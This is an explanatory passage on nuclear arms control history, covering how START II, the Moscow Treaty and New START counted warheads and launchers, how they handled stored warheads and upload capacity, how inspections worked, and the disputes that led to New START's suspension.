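The two presidents signed START II in January 1993, aiming for much lower numbers. *START II* set a first ceiling of between 3,800 and 4,250 attributed warheads, or fewer if a state preferred. A later ceiling would have been 3,000 to 3,500, and by then neither side could have kept any ICBM with more than one warhead.

Downloading was the cheapest way for a state to keep its existing missiles under those ceilings, but START I restricted how much it could download. START II would have let each side exceed both the total of 1,250 and the limit of 500 for other types. It would have allowed the removal of five warheads, instead of four, from up to 105 ICBMs of one type, which Russia needed to turn its six-warhead SS-19s into single-warhead missiles. It would also have ended the requirement to replace platforms.

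The last change matters most for upload capacity. A force of 500 Minuteman IIIs, downloaded from three warheads to one, has room for 1,000 more warheads. START I would have allowed that reduction only with 500 new platforms. Under START II the old platforms could have stayed, and the Air Force could have put the second and third warheads back on them.

START II would also have removed places for warheads, because it required the destruction of every SS-18. Under START I, Russia could keep 154 of these missiles, with 1,540 warheads. The United States could make much of its reduction by taking warheads off Minuteman and Trident missiles that it would keep. A breakout by both sides would therefore probably have favoured the United States, at least until Russia built new missiles. START II never entered into force, so START I's stricter rules continued to apply until 2009.

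### The removed warheads

Neither treaty said what a state had to do with a warhead after removing it. START I could require the Air Force to destroy the platform under a Minuteman's warheads, but it let the Air Force store the warheads themselves. The treaty used "warhead" only as a unit for counting, so its records did not cover actual warheads in storage. The parties did not have to declare those warheads' serial numbers or give notice when they moved them.

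The same was true of bomber weapons. The treaty required their storage areas to be at least 100 km from certain air bases, but neither side had to list those areas, and the treaty provided no specific way to check the distance. According to the American commentary, this rule had little practical effect and was included because Moscow wanted a parallel to the rules for ICBMs.

This omission was less serious under START I than under a treaty that counted only actual loads, because attribution counted most of the warhead places on ballistic missiles, whether or not they were filled. Attribution worked much less well for bombers, which together had room for thousands of uncounted weapons. It also offered no protection after the treaty ended, since the removed warheads could still exist when the rules keeping them off the missiles expired. The United States decided in 1994 to keep many of its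 removed warheads as a hedge.

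## The Moscow Treaty: only "operationally deployed" warheads

George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), or Moscow Treaty, on 24 May 2002, while START I was still in force. The new treaty was much shorter than START I, with five articles and fewer than 500 words, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*. It also set a much lower limit, requiring each country to reduce its "strategic nuclear warheads" to no more than "1700-2200" by 31 December 2012. A country with 2,200 warheads would have complied, so the lower figure had no practical effect.

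The treaty did not define a strategic nuclear warhead and had no counting rules. It referred instead to statements the two presidents made in late 2001. Bush had promised to cut "operationally deployed" strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. Putin had proposed a level of 1,500 to 2,200 without saying which warheads he meant. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* concludes that each country could apparently use its own definition.

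The treaty also set no interim limits, so a country could stop or reverse its reductions at any time before the final day. It was due to expire that same day unless the two sides extended it. Either side could withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason.

### What Washington counted

The Bush administration explained its definition to the Senate in a commentary that the Arms Control Association reproduces in *Letter of Transmittal and Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty*. It counted warheads on ICBMs in their launchers, warheads on SLBMs in their launchers aboard submarines, and nuclear weapons either loaded on heavy bombers or stored at heavy bomber bases. The definition works out as follows:

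| Where the warhead is | Operationally deployed? |
|---|---|
| On an ICBM in its silo | Yes |
| On an SLBM aboard a submarine in service | Yes |
| On a bomber, or in the weapons store of a bomber base | Yes |
| At a bomber base, but set aside as a spare | No |
| In storage at an ICBM base or a submarine base | No |
| Belonging to a submarine in overhaul | No |
| Removed from a missile and sent to a depot | No |

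The rule therefore counted bombs in bunkers at bomber bases but not Trident warheads in bunkers at submarine bases. If only loaded weapons had counted, almost no bomber weapons would have been included. But Kristensen points out in *United States Reaches Moscow Treaty Warhead Limit Early* that the rule left out hundreds of warheads stored at two submarine bases and three ICBM bases. The exemption for spares covered "a small number" at bomber bases, including some ICBM warheads, but the commentary gave no figure.

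The United States planned to keep 14 Trident submarines with 24 missiles each, and to have two submarines in overhaul at any time. If each missile normally carried four warheads, the Moscow Treaty count would exclude 192 warheads for the two submarines in overhaul, although START I still counted their tubes as full.

In July 2009 the American force counted as 5,916 warheads under START I, but a State Department report from the middle of that year listed only 2,126 operationally deployed warheads, the measure used in the Moscow Treaty.

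Russia did not adopt the American definition. In hearings published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002), Secretary of State Colin Powell told senators that Washington had proposed a detailed definition during the talks, "but we did not achieve it". Russian negotiators had suggested that they would reduce by eliminating or converting missiles, launchers and bombers, as under START I, but they did not commit to this.

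*Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)*, a timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that the United States was still worried in 2004 about how Russia intended to count its warheads. In 2005 the State Department reported that Russia could use the American definition or some other method. Russia published no count, but the two governments gave each other confidential briefings on their forces, so officials may have known more than the public did. Kristensen put Russia's operational strategic warheads at about 2,700 in early 2009, and NTI cites expert estimates of close to 2,600 a year later. Neither number would have shown a violation, because the deadline was still years away.

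### The responsive force

The American definition came from the Nuclear Posture Review, a classified study that the Pentagon sent to Congress on 31 December 2001. The review divided the arsenal into an operationally deployed force and a "responsive force" of warheads that could return to missiles and bombers. According to the parts published in the Defense Department's *Nuclear Posture Review [Excerpts]* (2002), crews could bring additional bombs out of storage in days or weeks, but adding warheads to ICBMs could take as long as a year for a single squadron.

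The responsive force was mainly meant to let a president enlarge the deployed force "in proportion to the severity of an evolving crisis". It was for what planners called potential contingencies, which were plausible but not immediate dangers, such as a new hostile coalition that included a member armed with weapons of mass destruction. The deployed force was meant to handle immediate dangers and surprises. The responsive force would also replace deployed weapons that proved unreliable.

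The Pentagon wrote that a nuclear conflict with Russia was plausible but not expected, and that the United States might need to revise its force levels if relations significantly worsened. The responsive force was thus partly a hedge against Russia, even though the administration presented the treaty as the product of a new friendship.

The administration did not announce a planned size for the responsive force. Bleek writes in *Nuclear Posture Review Released, Stresses Flexible Force Planning* that J. D. Crouch, an assistant secretary of defense, told reporters on 9 January 2002 that there had been "no final decisions". At the time the United States had an estimated 2,500 working warheads in an active reserve and another 2,500 in an inactive reserve, without batteries and other parts that wear out. Crouch said the responsive force would be part of the active reserve but distinct from it,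 and did not explain the difference.

The missiles that Washington planned to keep roughly indicate how many warheads it could have put back. The Pentagon's plan for 2012 had 500 Minuteman IIIs, which could carry three warheads each, and 336 Trident missiles, which START I counted as carrying eight each. The missiles alone therefore had room for 1,500 + 2,688 = 4,188 warheads, nearly twice the treaty's limit for all warheads. The usable number was lower because the Air Force had already downloaded some Minutemen under START I and two submarines would be in overhaul.

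The reductions were also provisional. The Pentagon planned to reach 3,800 deployed warheads by 2007 and then decide how to make further cuts. Crouch said periodic reviews might lead the administration to halt the reductions or increase the deployed force.

### What each side wanted

Russia wanted a treaty modeled on START but with a lower limit, preferably 1,500 warheads. Bush preferred to make cuts unilaterally and said he did not need "endless hours of arms control discussions", though he offered to write the numbers on a piece of paper. Powell later described the American message to Putin as "Come with us or not." The United States had already decided on its own reductions, so Russia had little to offer in exchange for stricter rules.

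Russia objected to the responsive force within hours of Crouch's briefing. It repeated that reductions should be irreversible and verifiable, not solely "on paper". It then insisted that the treaty require the destruction of warheads removed from service, as well as of missiles and other delivery vehicles. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin had already agreed in 1997 on a framework for a START III treaty that included warhead destruction and a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 deployed warheads. The two countries never concluded that treaty.

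American negotiators replied that no earlier treaty had required the destruction of warheads. By mid-March 2002 Russia had softened its demand, and its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said that the removed warheads could be stored "for some period of time".

Russia then tried to solve the problem through the counting rules. It reportedly proposed counting every missile and bomber as carrying the most warheads it could hold, with no credit for downloading. A country could then have lowered its total only by destroying delivery vehicles, and the remaining ones would have had no uncounted space for stored warheads. This would have been stricter than START I, which allowed some downloading. It would also have limited upload capacity without inspections of warhead bunkers, so it seems a better idea than the demand it replaced.

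The Bush administration rejected it, mainly because it wanted to be able to restore warheads at short notice. Cost was another objection. The Navy was converting four Tridents to carry conventional weapons and did not want to remove their missile tubes, and the Air Force used many of its nuclear-capable bombers for conventional missions. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the United States would have had nearly 4,000 warheads under the treaty, instead of 2,200, if the count had included the weapons that these systems and submarines in overhaul could carry.

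The United States reportedly asked for still more freedom, including the right to withdraw on 45 days' notice and to exceed the limit temporarily if international circumstances warranted it. It did not need the right to exceed the limit, because the treaty had no interim limits and so allowed any number of warheads until the last day.

In early May, Russia accepted the American position on counting warheads. In return it got a legally binding treaty, which Pentagon officials had opposed. Powell supported one because he thought it would help Putin against critics at home. Senators Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms had also written to the White House demanding that any agreement come to the Senate as a treaty. Russian officials saw the result as a success because Russia's forces were shrinking for lack of money and the treaty committed the United States to shrink its forces too.

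General Yuriy Baluyevskiy of the Russian General Staff said after the signing that the question of stored warheads was still open and that the treaty's implementation commission could discuss it. Those discussions never took place.

### Relying on START I inspections

The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own. American negotiators suggested extra visits and data exchanges, and Russia wanted a formal system, but the two sides could not agree on the details. Both governments said they would rely on START I's inspections.

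Those inspections could not confirm the new limit, because inspectors checked only that a missile did not exceed its assigned number of warheads. If a Trident missile counted as eight warheads, an inspector might not learn whether it carried eight or four. That difference did not matter under START I, but most of the American reduction under the Moscow Treaty depended on it.

START I was also due to expire in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline. Senator Richard Lugar raised this gap at the first hearing, and Powell answered that there were seven years to deal with it. A working group on transparency met four times, the last in January 2005, before the two governments disbanded it. START I expired without a replacement in force.

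Powell accepted that the treaty was "not constructed to be verifiable" as American law defined the term. He argued that this did not matter, because the United States would have made the same reductions whatever Russia did. That is a reasonable defence of the American cuts, but it doesn't explain how either side could tell whether the other had complied.

### The Senate debate

Biden, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, supported the treaty but challenged Powell's claim that it resembled earlier ones in leaving warheads intact. He said earlier treaties had required countries to destroy launchers, so a removed warhead could not easily go back into service. Under the Moscow Treaty, a country could keep the launcher in place, store the warhead elsewhere, and "rapidly marry them up again". He shared Lugar's worry that leftover Russian warheads were not secure and could fall into the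 wrong hands. He also worried about how other countries would interpret the American ability to return to about 6,000 warheads.

Powell replied that the United States was taking some submarines and missiles out of service, and that the Russians had a good idea of how many warheads it could restore and had signed anyway. He expected both countries to get rid of weapons they did not need, because storage was expensive. As an example, he recalled that American officials had feared Soviet tanks parked east of the Urals might return to Europe, but after watching them for a time he had concluded that they were in "the biggest junkyard in the world".

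In his written statement, Powell also defended the stored warheads as a hedge, noting that Russia was still making new warheads and the United States was not. This argument justifies keeping some reserve but doesn't establish how large it should be, and the treaty set no limit on its size. Powell told the committee that the treaty "will allow you to have as many warheads as you want."

Senator John Kerry argued that the administration's case contradicted itself. He could not see which remaining adversary required 1,700 warheads if Russia was now a partner, and he argued that the treaty needed verification and destruction if the stored weapons were a hedge against Russia. He also worried that more Russian warheads in storage would give terrorists more to steal. Powell said that the treaty had nothing to do with that problem, which the United States was addressing through the Nunn-Lugar programme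 by helping Russia secure and dismantle weapons.

Lugar, who had helped create that programme, shared some of the concern about Russian storage but defended the treaty. In the floor debate he praised it for giving each side "maximum flexibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays*. Senator Jack Reed objected that the United States would still have about 6,000 nuclear weapons after carrying out the treaty. "There will just be more weapons in storage," he said (Fox News, 2015).

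The Senate approved the treaty 95 to 0 on 6 March 2003. Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate ever considered", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves U.S.-Russian Treaty to Cut Some Nuclear Weapons*. Biden said he had "many reservations" but thought other countries would see a rejection as bad faith. Senators had earlier voted 50 to 45 against an amendment requiring annual intelligence reports on how well the United States could monitor Russian compliance, but they did require the president to report each year on both countries' progress. The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, approved the treaty 294 to 134 in May, and it entered into force on 1 June 2003.

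### 2,200 deployed and 9,400 in all

The United States reached 2,200 deployed strategic warheads in early February 2009, more than three years ahead of the deadline. Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, announced this based on government information. The government kept the total secret, so he and Robert Norris of the Natural Resources Defense Council estimated the rest of the arsenal. They put the military stockpile at about 5,200 warheads, of which about 2,700 were deployed, including 500 nonstrategic ones. Another 4,200 warheads were retired but still intact and awaiting dismantlement, which brought the total to about 9,400. The Associated Press had recently reported an American "stockpile" of about 2,300, apparently mistaking the deployed warheads for the whole stockpile.

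The Moscow Treaty required only that warheads leave deployment, so the United States could comply by moving them into storage. Powell had put the starting level at 5,000 to 6,000 deployed strategic warheads, which means roughly 2,800 to 3,800 left deployment by 2009. The actual number may have been smaller if his figures partly reflected START I's attribution rules.

Retirement followed from separate, unilateral decisions to shrink the stockpile, which fell from roughly 10,000 warheads in 2004 to about 5,200 in 2009. More warheads left the stockpile than left deployment, so the reserve shrank from about 5,000 to about 2,500. The published figures don't show whether the retired warheads had come off missiles or were older ones already in reserve.

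Powell's forecast on this point was more accurate than his critics feared, since the United States gave up many warheads that the treaty let it keep. But 4,200 warheads were still awaiting dismantlement in 2009, so most of the roughly 4,800 that left the stockpile probably still existed, although some of the 4,200 may have been retired earlier.

New START replaced the Moscow Treaty on 5 February 2011, almost two years before the limit of 2,200 warheads would have taken effect. Neither country was therefore ever legally bound to be at or below it.

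## New START: a ceiling on deployed and nondeployed launchers together

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It counted the warheads actually on each missile, as Washington had done under the Moscow Treaty, and brought back detailed definitions, data exchanges and inspections like those of START I. It also put one ceiling on all launchers and heavy bombers, both deployed and nondeployed.

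Article II, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, gave each side seven years from entry into force to get down to:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and counted for those bombers
- 800 deployed and nondeployed launchers and heavy bombers

The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, and its ceilings applied seven years later, from 5 February 2018. Each side could choose its own mix of missiles and bombers. The treaty dropped START I's separate limits on mobile missiles and heavy ICBMs.

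### What counted toward each ceiling

The treaty's Protocol treats launchers used for training and space launches like test launchers, counting them as nondeployed even when they contain a missile. A submarine tube containing a missile is deployed only if the submarine is operational. A missile is deployed if it is in a deployed launcher, so the number of deployed missiles always equals the number of deployed missile launchers.

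The test for bombers is different. A heavy bomber counts as deployed if it is equipped for nuclear weapons, unless it is a test aircraft or is at a repair or production plant. It does not need to have weapons on board or nearby.

For missiles, New START counted each reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as one warhead, whatever it contained. According to the Congressional Research Service, a conventional warhead on a Trident would have counted toward the limit of 1,550 just as a nuclear one did.

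The rules give these results:

| Item | Toward 700 | Toward 1,550 | Toward 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo with a one-warhead missile | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty silo | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Test silo with a missile inside | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Submarine tube with a four-warhead missile | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Empty submarine tube | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nuclear-equipped bomber at its base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nuclear-equipped bomber at a repair plant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
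| Missile in a depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warhead in a bunker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The treaty tracked the missiles in the second-to-last row but did not cap their number. Each side had to keep its nondeployed missiles at declared sites such as depots, repair shops, submarine bases and test ranges, and could have them in transit between sites for no more than 30 days. Keeping a missile at an undeclared site, or at a site other than the one listed in the shared database, was a violation. The treaty did not cap or track stored warheads.

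Under Article III, the treaty also stopped covering a type of missile once its owner had eliminated or converted every launcher intended for it. Any missiles of that type still in storage were then no longer tracked. This rule makes sense only if new launchers for them are slow to build and easy to spot.

### Why the negotiators added a third ceiling

The decision to leave out stored warheads came before the negotiations began. In April 2009 Obama and Medvedev announced that the talks would concern "the reduction and limitation of strategic offensive arms". The Congressional Research Service takes this wording to mean that the talks would not cover missile defences, nonstrategic weapons or nondeployed stockpiles.

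In July 2009 the two presidents agreed that the treaty would set a limit of between 500 and 1,100 delivery vehicles and a limit of between 1,500 and 1,675 warheads. The third limit, on deployed and nondeployed launchers together, came later in the negotiations.

New START needed a third ceiling because it had changed the definition of a deployed launcher. Suppose a state has 1,000 silos, 700 with missiles inside and 300 empty. START I would generally have counted 1,000 deployed missiles. New START counts 700, which meets the first ceiling, but the state could load stored missiles into the other 300 silos at any time. To meet the third ceiling, the state must eliminate or convert 200 silos, which leaves at most 100 empty silos to refill.

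According to the State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, the ceiling of 800 was meant to limit each side's ability to "break out" by restricting the empty launchers and nondeployed bombers available for deployment. A state that kept to the ceiling could have no more than 800 launchers and bombers, however many missiles it had in storage. Deploying all of them would have put it 100 over the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, or about 14%.

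The ceiling applied to the total of deployed and nondeployed launchers, with no separate limit on nondeployed ones, so a state with 500 deployed missiles and bombers could keep 300 launchers empty. It also did not limit empty warhead places on missiles already in their silos, which gave the United States most of its room for expansion.

The United States had converted five ICBM silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to hold missile defence interceptors. Russian officials feared that it could also achieve breakout by converting more silos and then quickly turning them back. Russia first wanted the five silos restored, or at least counted. The United States refused but agreed to convert no more, and Russia accepted that the five would not count. The treaty also banned converting interceptor launchers into ICBM launchers.

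### Dropping the limits on stored mobile missiles

New START dropped START I's caps on nondeployed mobile ICBMs and their launchers, and ended the permanent monitoring of missile factories. Russia had asked for looser rules, partly because the old ones affected only its own forces.

Washington agreed because it was much less worried about breakout than it had been in the 1980s. It had tracked Russian mobile missiles for 15 years and was confident it knew how many there were. The Soviet Union had built dozens of new missiles a year, but by 2010 Russia was adding fewer than ten. One American inspector at Votkinsk said months could pass without a missile to inspect. The Congressional Research Service also doubts that Russian crews could have reloaded mobile launchers in the middle of a nuclear war, since they had never practised it.

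These were reasonable judgments about the Russia of 2010, but two of them depended on conditions Russia could change, since it could build missiles faster and train crews to reload. The remaining protection was the ceiling of 800, because a mobile launcher counted toward it as soon as it left the factory.

Critics found a possible loophole in that protection. The Protocol defined a mobile launcher as an erector-launcher together with the "self-propelled device" on which it is mounted. Railway wagons are not self-propelled, so Christopher Ford and others asked whether Russia could put stored ICBMs on trains without counting the launchers. Defenders of the treaty answered that the Protocol's general definition of an ICBM launcher covered any device for launching an ICBM. Their reading seems better. Nobody had to settle the question, because neither country had missiles on trains at the time.

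### Fitting the American force under 800

The Obama administration sent its first plan to the Senate in May 2010. It provided for deploying up to 420 ICBMs, 240 SLBMs and 60 bombers, a total of 720, which was 20 over the treaty's limit. Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the United States would need a few more reductions but had seven years to decide which ones to make.

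The Pentagon announced the final plan on 8 April 2014:

| | Deployed | Nondeployed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 400 | 54 | 454 |
| Submarine tubes | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| Heavy bombers | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| Total | 700 | 100 | 800 |

The 54 nondeployed ICBM launchers were 50 empty Minuteman silos and four test launchers. The 40 nondeployed tubes belonged to the two Trident submarines that the Navy expected to have in overhaul at any given time.

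The Air Force removed the missiles from the 50 silos but kept the silos usable, partly because of domestic politics. The Pentagon had asked for money to study the environmental effects of eliminating silos, and several members of Congress objected because they thought the study would lead to the loss of a whole squadron. Some wanted to keep all 450 operational silos, even if not all of them held missiles. Congress then allowed the Pentagon to spend only half of the study's money until the Pentagon submitted its plan for the force.

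An empty silo still counted toward the limit of 800, so the United States had to reduce its count elsewhere to keep its 50 empty silos. The Navy's 14 Trident submarines had 24 tubes each, or 336 in all. Together with 454 ICBM launchers and 66 heavy bombers, they would have brought the total to 856. The Navy disabled four tubes on each submarine, which removed 56 from the count and brought the total to exactly 800. Russia later disputed that conversion.

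Not all of the 100 nondeployed launchers could readily have been used for breakout. A submarine in overhaul cannot go to sea until the work is finished, and the test launchers were not part of the operational force. The 50 silos were the most useful part of the reserve. Refilling them would have added 50 warheads with one on each missile, or 150 with three on each, which is about a tenth of the treaty's warhead limit.

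The United States met the ceilings while destroying few launchers that were still in use. Much of what it removed from the count was equipment it had stopped using for nuclear missions, such as its B-1 bombers, four Trident submarines already converted to carry cruise missiles, and 100 silos that had stood empty for years. The Air Force planned to fill those silos with gravel. The United States reduced its warheads mainly by loading missiles with fewer than they could carry.

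### One submarine under three treaties

The warhead count for a single submarine depends heavily on the definitions. Suppose a submarine carries 24 Trident missiles with four warheads each, for a total of 96. It later enters the shipyard for a long overhaul, and the Navy removes the missiles and stores the warheads. The Moscow Treaty row uses the American definition, which Russia never accepted.

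| Treaty | At sea | In overhaul |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 24 deployed missiles, 192 warheads | 24 deployed missiles, 192 warheads |
| Moscow Treaty | 96 warheads | 0 warheads |
| New START | 24 deployed missiles, 96 warheads, 24 launchers toward the 800 | 0 deployed missiles, 0 warheads, 24 launchers toward the 800 |

START I's fixed eight warheads per Trident gave twice the real number at sea, and the same figure for the empty submarine.

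The Moscow Treaty did not count submarines in overhaul or limit launch tubes, so a country could have any number of submarines in overhaul.

New START counted the warheads actually loaded on the submarine's missiles at sea, and it still counted the submarine's 24 launchers during the overhaul. The 24 removed missiles could also be tracked, because the Navy had to report their removal and keep them at declared sites. The treaty did not track the 96 warheads after they were removed. The Navy could have dismantled them, stored them nearby or loaded them onto another submarine, and New START would have counted them again only if they were loaded onto another submarine.

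The same effect appears in the official data. Between March and September 2020, the American count rose from 655 to 675 deployed missiles and bombers, and from 1,373 to 1,457 warheads. The Congressional Research Service attributes the increase to a submarine that had probably come out of maintenance. If the increase was all missiles, they carried an average of 4.2 warheads each, close to the average of about 4.4 for the whole Trident force in March 2021, when it had 912 warheads on 206 deployed missiles.

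By September 2016 the American count had fallen to 1,367 warheads on 681 missiles and bombers, below both ceilings, because the Navy had temporarily taken missiles off submarines while it worked on their tubes. Some analysts asked whether Obama had instead decided to disarm further on his own. An actual count is accurate for the day the owner takes it, but it can change by dozens of warheads without any change of policy.

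### Why a bomber counted as one warhead

Because bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons, an inspector would have found none to count. The negotiators agreed on an arbitrary count of one warhead per bomber, because a count of zero would have made bombers look harmless.

The rule greatly understated what bombers could carry. If each of the 60 American bombers in the 2014 plan could carry 16 weapons, they could carry 960 in total but would count as 60. The treaty did not limit the bombs and cruise missiles stored in bunkers at the bombers' bases. START I had also undercounted bomber weapons, though by less for bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

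The bomber rule is the main reason independent estimates of deployed American warheads are higher than the treaty's figures. Kristensen and colleagues, for example, treat the weapons stored at bomber bases as deployed. The Congressional Research Service estimated that American forces in 2010 had 2,152 warheads, including 500 for 94 bombers. The United States declared 1,800 in the first exchange of data under New START, early in 2011. Counting each bomber as one warhead reduces the estimate to 1,746, slightly below the declared number, so the bomber rule accounts for the whole difference.

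Counting each bomber as one warhead explains less of the Russian gap. The same report estimates that Russia had 2,787 warheads in 2010, including 856 for 77 bombers, while Russia declared 1,537. Counting the bombers as one each reduces the estimate to 2,008, still 471 more than Russia declared. But the estimate covered 620 missiles and bombers, and Russia declared only 521 as deployed. Some of the rest were probably out of service, and some of the missiles may have carried fewer warheads than the estimate assumed.

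A country that wanted more weapons under New START could therefore have shifted toward bombers, because an aircraft that could carry 16 or more weapons took up only one place under each ceiling. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, and crews have to load them first, so they are less suited to a surprise attack than missiles. That makes the rule easier to defend as a limit on weapons ready for immediate use, but it is hard to defend as a measure of how many weapons a country could deliver in a longer crisis.

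### How the two sides checked the count

New START extended START I's system of unique identifiers from mobile ICBMs to every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber it covered. The treaty's database listed the identifiers at each site, and the two sides exchanged a full update every six months.

Between updates, each side had to notify the other whenever it moved a missile from one declared site to another, installed one in a launcher or removed one. The two sides had exchanged 19,852 notifications by 1 April 2020, or about six a day since the treaty entered into force. To conceal a missile, a side would have had to keep it out of these records and also hide it from satellites.

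Inspectors then checked samples of the data. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten, called Type One, took place at ICBM, submarine and bomber bases. Up to eight, called Type Two, took place at depots, repair shops, test ranges and other sites that held only nondeployed items, or at previously declared sites that were no longer in use. START I had allowed 28, but a Type One inspection combined two jobs that START I had kept separate, so the Congressional Research Service regards the two totals as roughly equivalent.

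At a missile base, a Type One inspection worked in this order:

1. The hosts told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile at the base.
2. The inspectors chose one missile.
3. The hosts could cover its reentry vehicles, but each one had to remain distinguishable under its cover.
4. The inspectors counted them and compared the result with the number they had just received.

The order matters because the hosts had to commit to a number for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose.

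Inspecting only ten missiles a year can still deter large-scale cheating. Suppose a state has 400 missiles and secretly puts two extra warheads on 40 of them. If inspectors choose ten missiles a year and each is equally likely to be overloaded, they have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of finding at least one violation. If the state overloads only four missiles, the chance falls to about 10%, but the state gains only eight warheads.

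The real odds were lower because some of the ten inspections went to bomber bases and inspectors could not examine missiles on a submarine at sea. Inspections also could not prevent a country from suddenly adding warheads to its missiles. Inspectors could confirm that a missile carried one warhead on the day they visited, but they had no right to look in the bunker where the country stored the other two warheads.

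In Type Two inspections, inspectors could read the identifiers on missiles in a depot and compare them with the database. This let them confirm that the missiles were where their owner said they were and had not moved into the deployed force without a report. The treaty provided no such check for stored warheads.

Both countries used all their permitted inspections in each of the first nine years, including the years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In April 2021 the State Department certified that Russia was in compliance through the end of 2020.

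### The dispute over converted launchers

New START let a state remove a launcher from the count by disabling it, which was much cheaper than the destruction that START I had required. Under START I, the U.S. Navy had to cut the whole missile section out of a submarine before its tubes stopped counting. Under New START, it could disable individual tubes by removing their hatches and certain related parts, and the submarine could still carry missiles in the others. Bombers could also be removed from the count if they were altered so that they could not carry nuclear weapons.

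A state could also devise its own method. It might have to demonstrate the method to the other side, but the other side could not veto it.

On 5 February 2018, the day the ceilings took effect, Russia announced that it had met them and complained about how the United States had done so. Its foreign ministry said it could not confirm that the American conversions had left submarine tubes permanently unable to launch Trident missiles, or bombers permanently unable to carry nuclear weapons. It said Washington had wrongly excluded 101 launchers and bombers from its count: 56 submarine tubes, 41 B-52 bombers and four silos that the United States described as training silos.

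If Russia was right, the American total was 901 instead of 800. Russia's figure of 56 submarine launchers matches the four tubes on each of 14 submarines, so the two governments agreed on what the Navy had altered but disagreed on whether it could easily undo the work.

The United States replied that its procedures were sufficient and met the treaty's terms. Its legal case for the tubes and bombers was strong, because the treaty Russia had signed required a demonstration but gave Russia no right to demand changes. Russia's practical concern was still fair, because a converted tube remains in a working submarine beside 20 others that fire the same missile, and the Navy has spare missiles and warheads. If the Navy could restore all 56 tubes and put eight warheads on each missile, it would add 448 warheads. The public record doesn't show how long this would take or what it would cost.

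The negotiators had foreseen a similar problem with the four Trident submarines that carry cruise missiles, so they let Russian inspectors check them again after the first demonstration, up to six times over the life of the treaty and no more than twice for any one submarine. Similar repeat checks, with an agreed estimate of how long restoration would take, might have dealt with Russia's complaint about the converted Trident launchers better than an argument over whether the conversion was permanent.

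Russia used the dispute as leverage over the treaty's future. In March 2019 its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said Moscow would not discuss an extension until the United States addressed Russia's concerns about conversion, according to the Congressional Research Service. In early 2021 Moscow nevertheless agreed to extend the treaty for five years, with 101 items still in dispute.

### The last data and the suspension

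Both countries met the ceilings by the February 2018 deadline, though Russia had earlier gone well above the one on deployed warheads. It declared 1,796 in September 2016 because it was putting new missiles into service faster than it retired old ones. The excess was legal because the limit did not yet apply. Some American commentators thought Russia was preparing to leave the treaty, but it had come down to 1,444 by the deadline.

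The last full exchange of data gave the position on 1 September 2022:

| | United States | Russia | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 659 | 540 | 700 |
| Warheads counted | 1,420 | 1,549 | 1,550 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 759 | 800 |

Subtracting the first row from the third gives 141 nondeployed launchers and bombers for the United States and 219 for Russia. Russia had more because it had deployed fewer missiles and bombers, which left more room under the third ceiling for nondeployed launchers and bombers. Russia did not publish a breakdown, so outsiders could not tell how many of the 219 were usable and how many were test launchers or old ones awaiting elimination.

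By then the two sides had not inspected each other's bases for more than two years. They had stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. In August 2022 Russia told Washington that it was temporarily withdrawing its sites from inspection, and said that Western sanctions made it difficult for its inspectors to travel to the United States. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation for refusing inspections and failing to meet in the treaty's consultative commission.

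Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, and linked the decision to American support for Ukraine. The foreign ministry said Russia would still respect the treaty's three ceilings, but Russia stopped supplying the data and notifications that would have let the United States check this. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It then withheld its own six-monthly data in March and most of its notifications in June, although it published its totals for March 2023.

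In its report on 2023, the State Department said it could not certify that Russia had stayed within the 1,550-warhead limit. It judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times, but had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Russia had last declared 1,549 warheads, so returning a single missile with two warheads to a submarine could have put it over. Without inspections or notifications, American intelligence could still rule out a large increase, but it could not determine whether Russia was a few warheads over the limit.

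## The warhead reserves that no treaty counted

New START's last full exchange of data, in September 2022, counted 1,420 American and 1,549 Russian warheads. Each country had more than three times as many once stored and retired warheads are included. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, give these estimates for January 2026, treating weapons at bomber bases as deployed:

| | United States | Russia |
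|---|---|---|
| Deployed strategic | 1,670 | 1,796 |
| Deployed nonstrategic | about 100 | 0 |
| Stored strategic | about 1,830 | 810 |
| Stored nonstrategic | about 100 | 1,794 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| Total | 5,042 | 5,420 |

The United States has more than twice as many strategic warheads in reserve as Russia. Summary tables usually combine strategic and nonstrategic warheads into one reserve figure for each country, about 1,930 for the United States and 2,604 for Russia, which makes the Russian reserve look a third larger.

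Russia's 1,794 nonstrategic warheads are for ships, shorter-range aircraft, air defences and army missiles. They matter in a regional war, but Russia could have deployed every one of them without breaking New START, which covered only long-range weapons.

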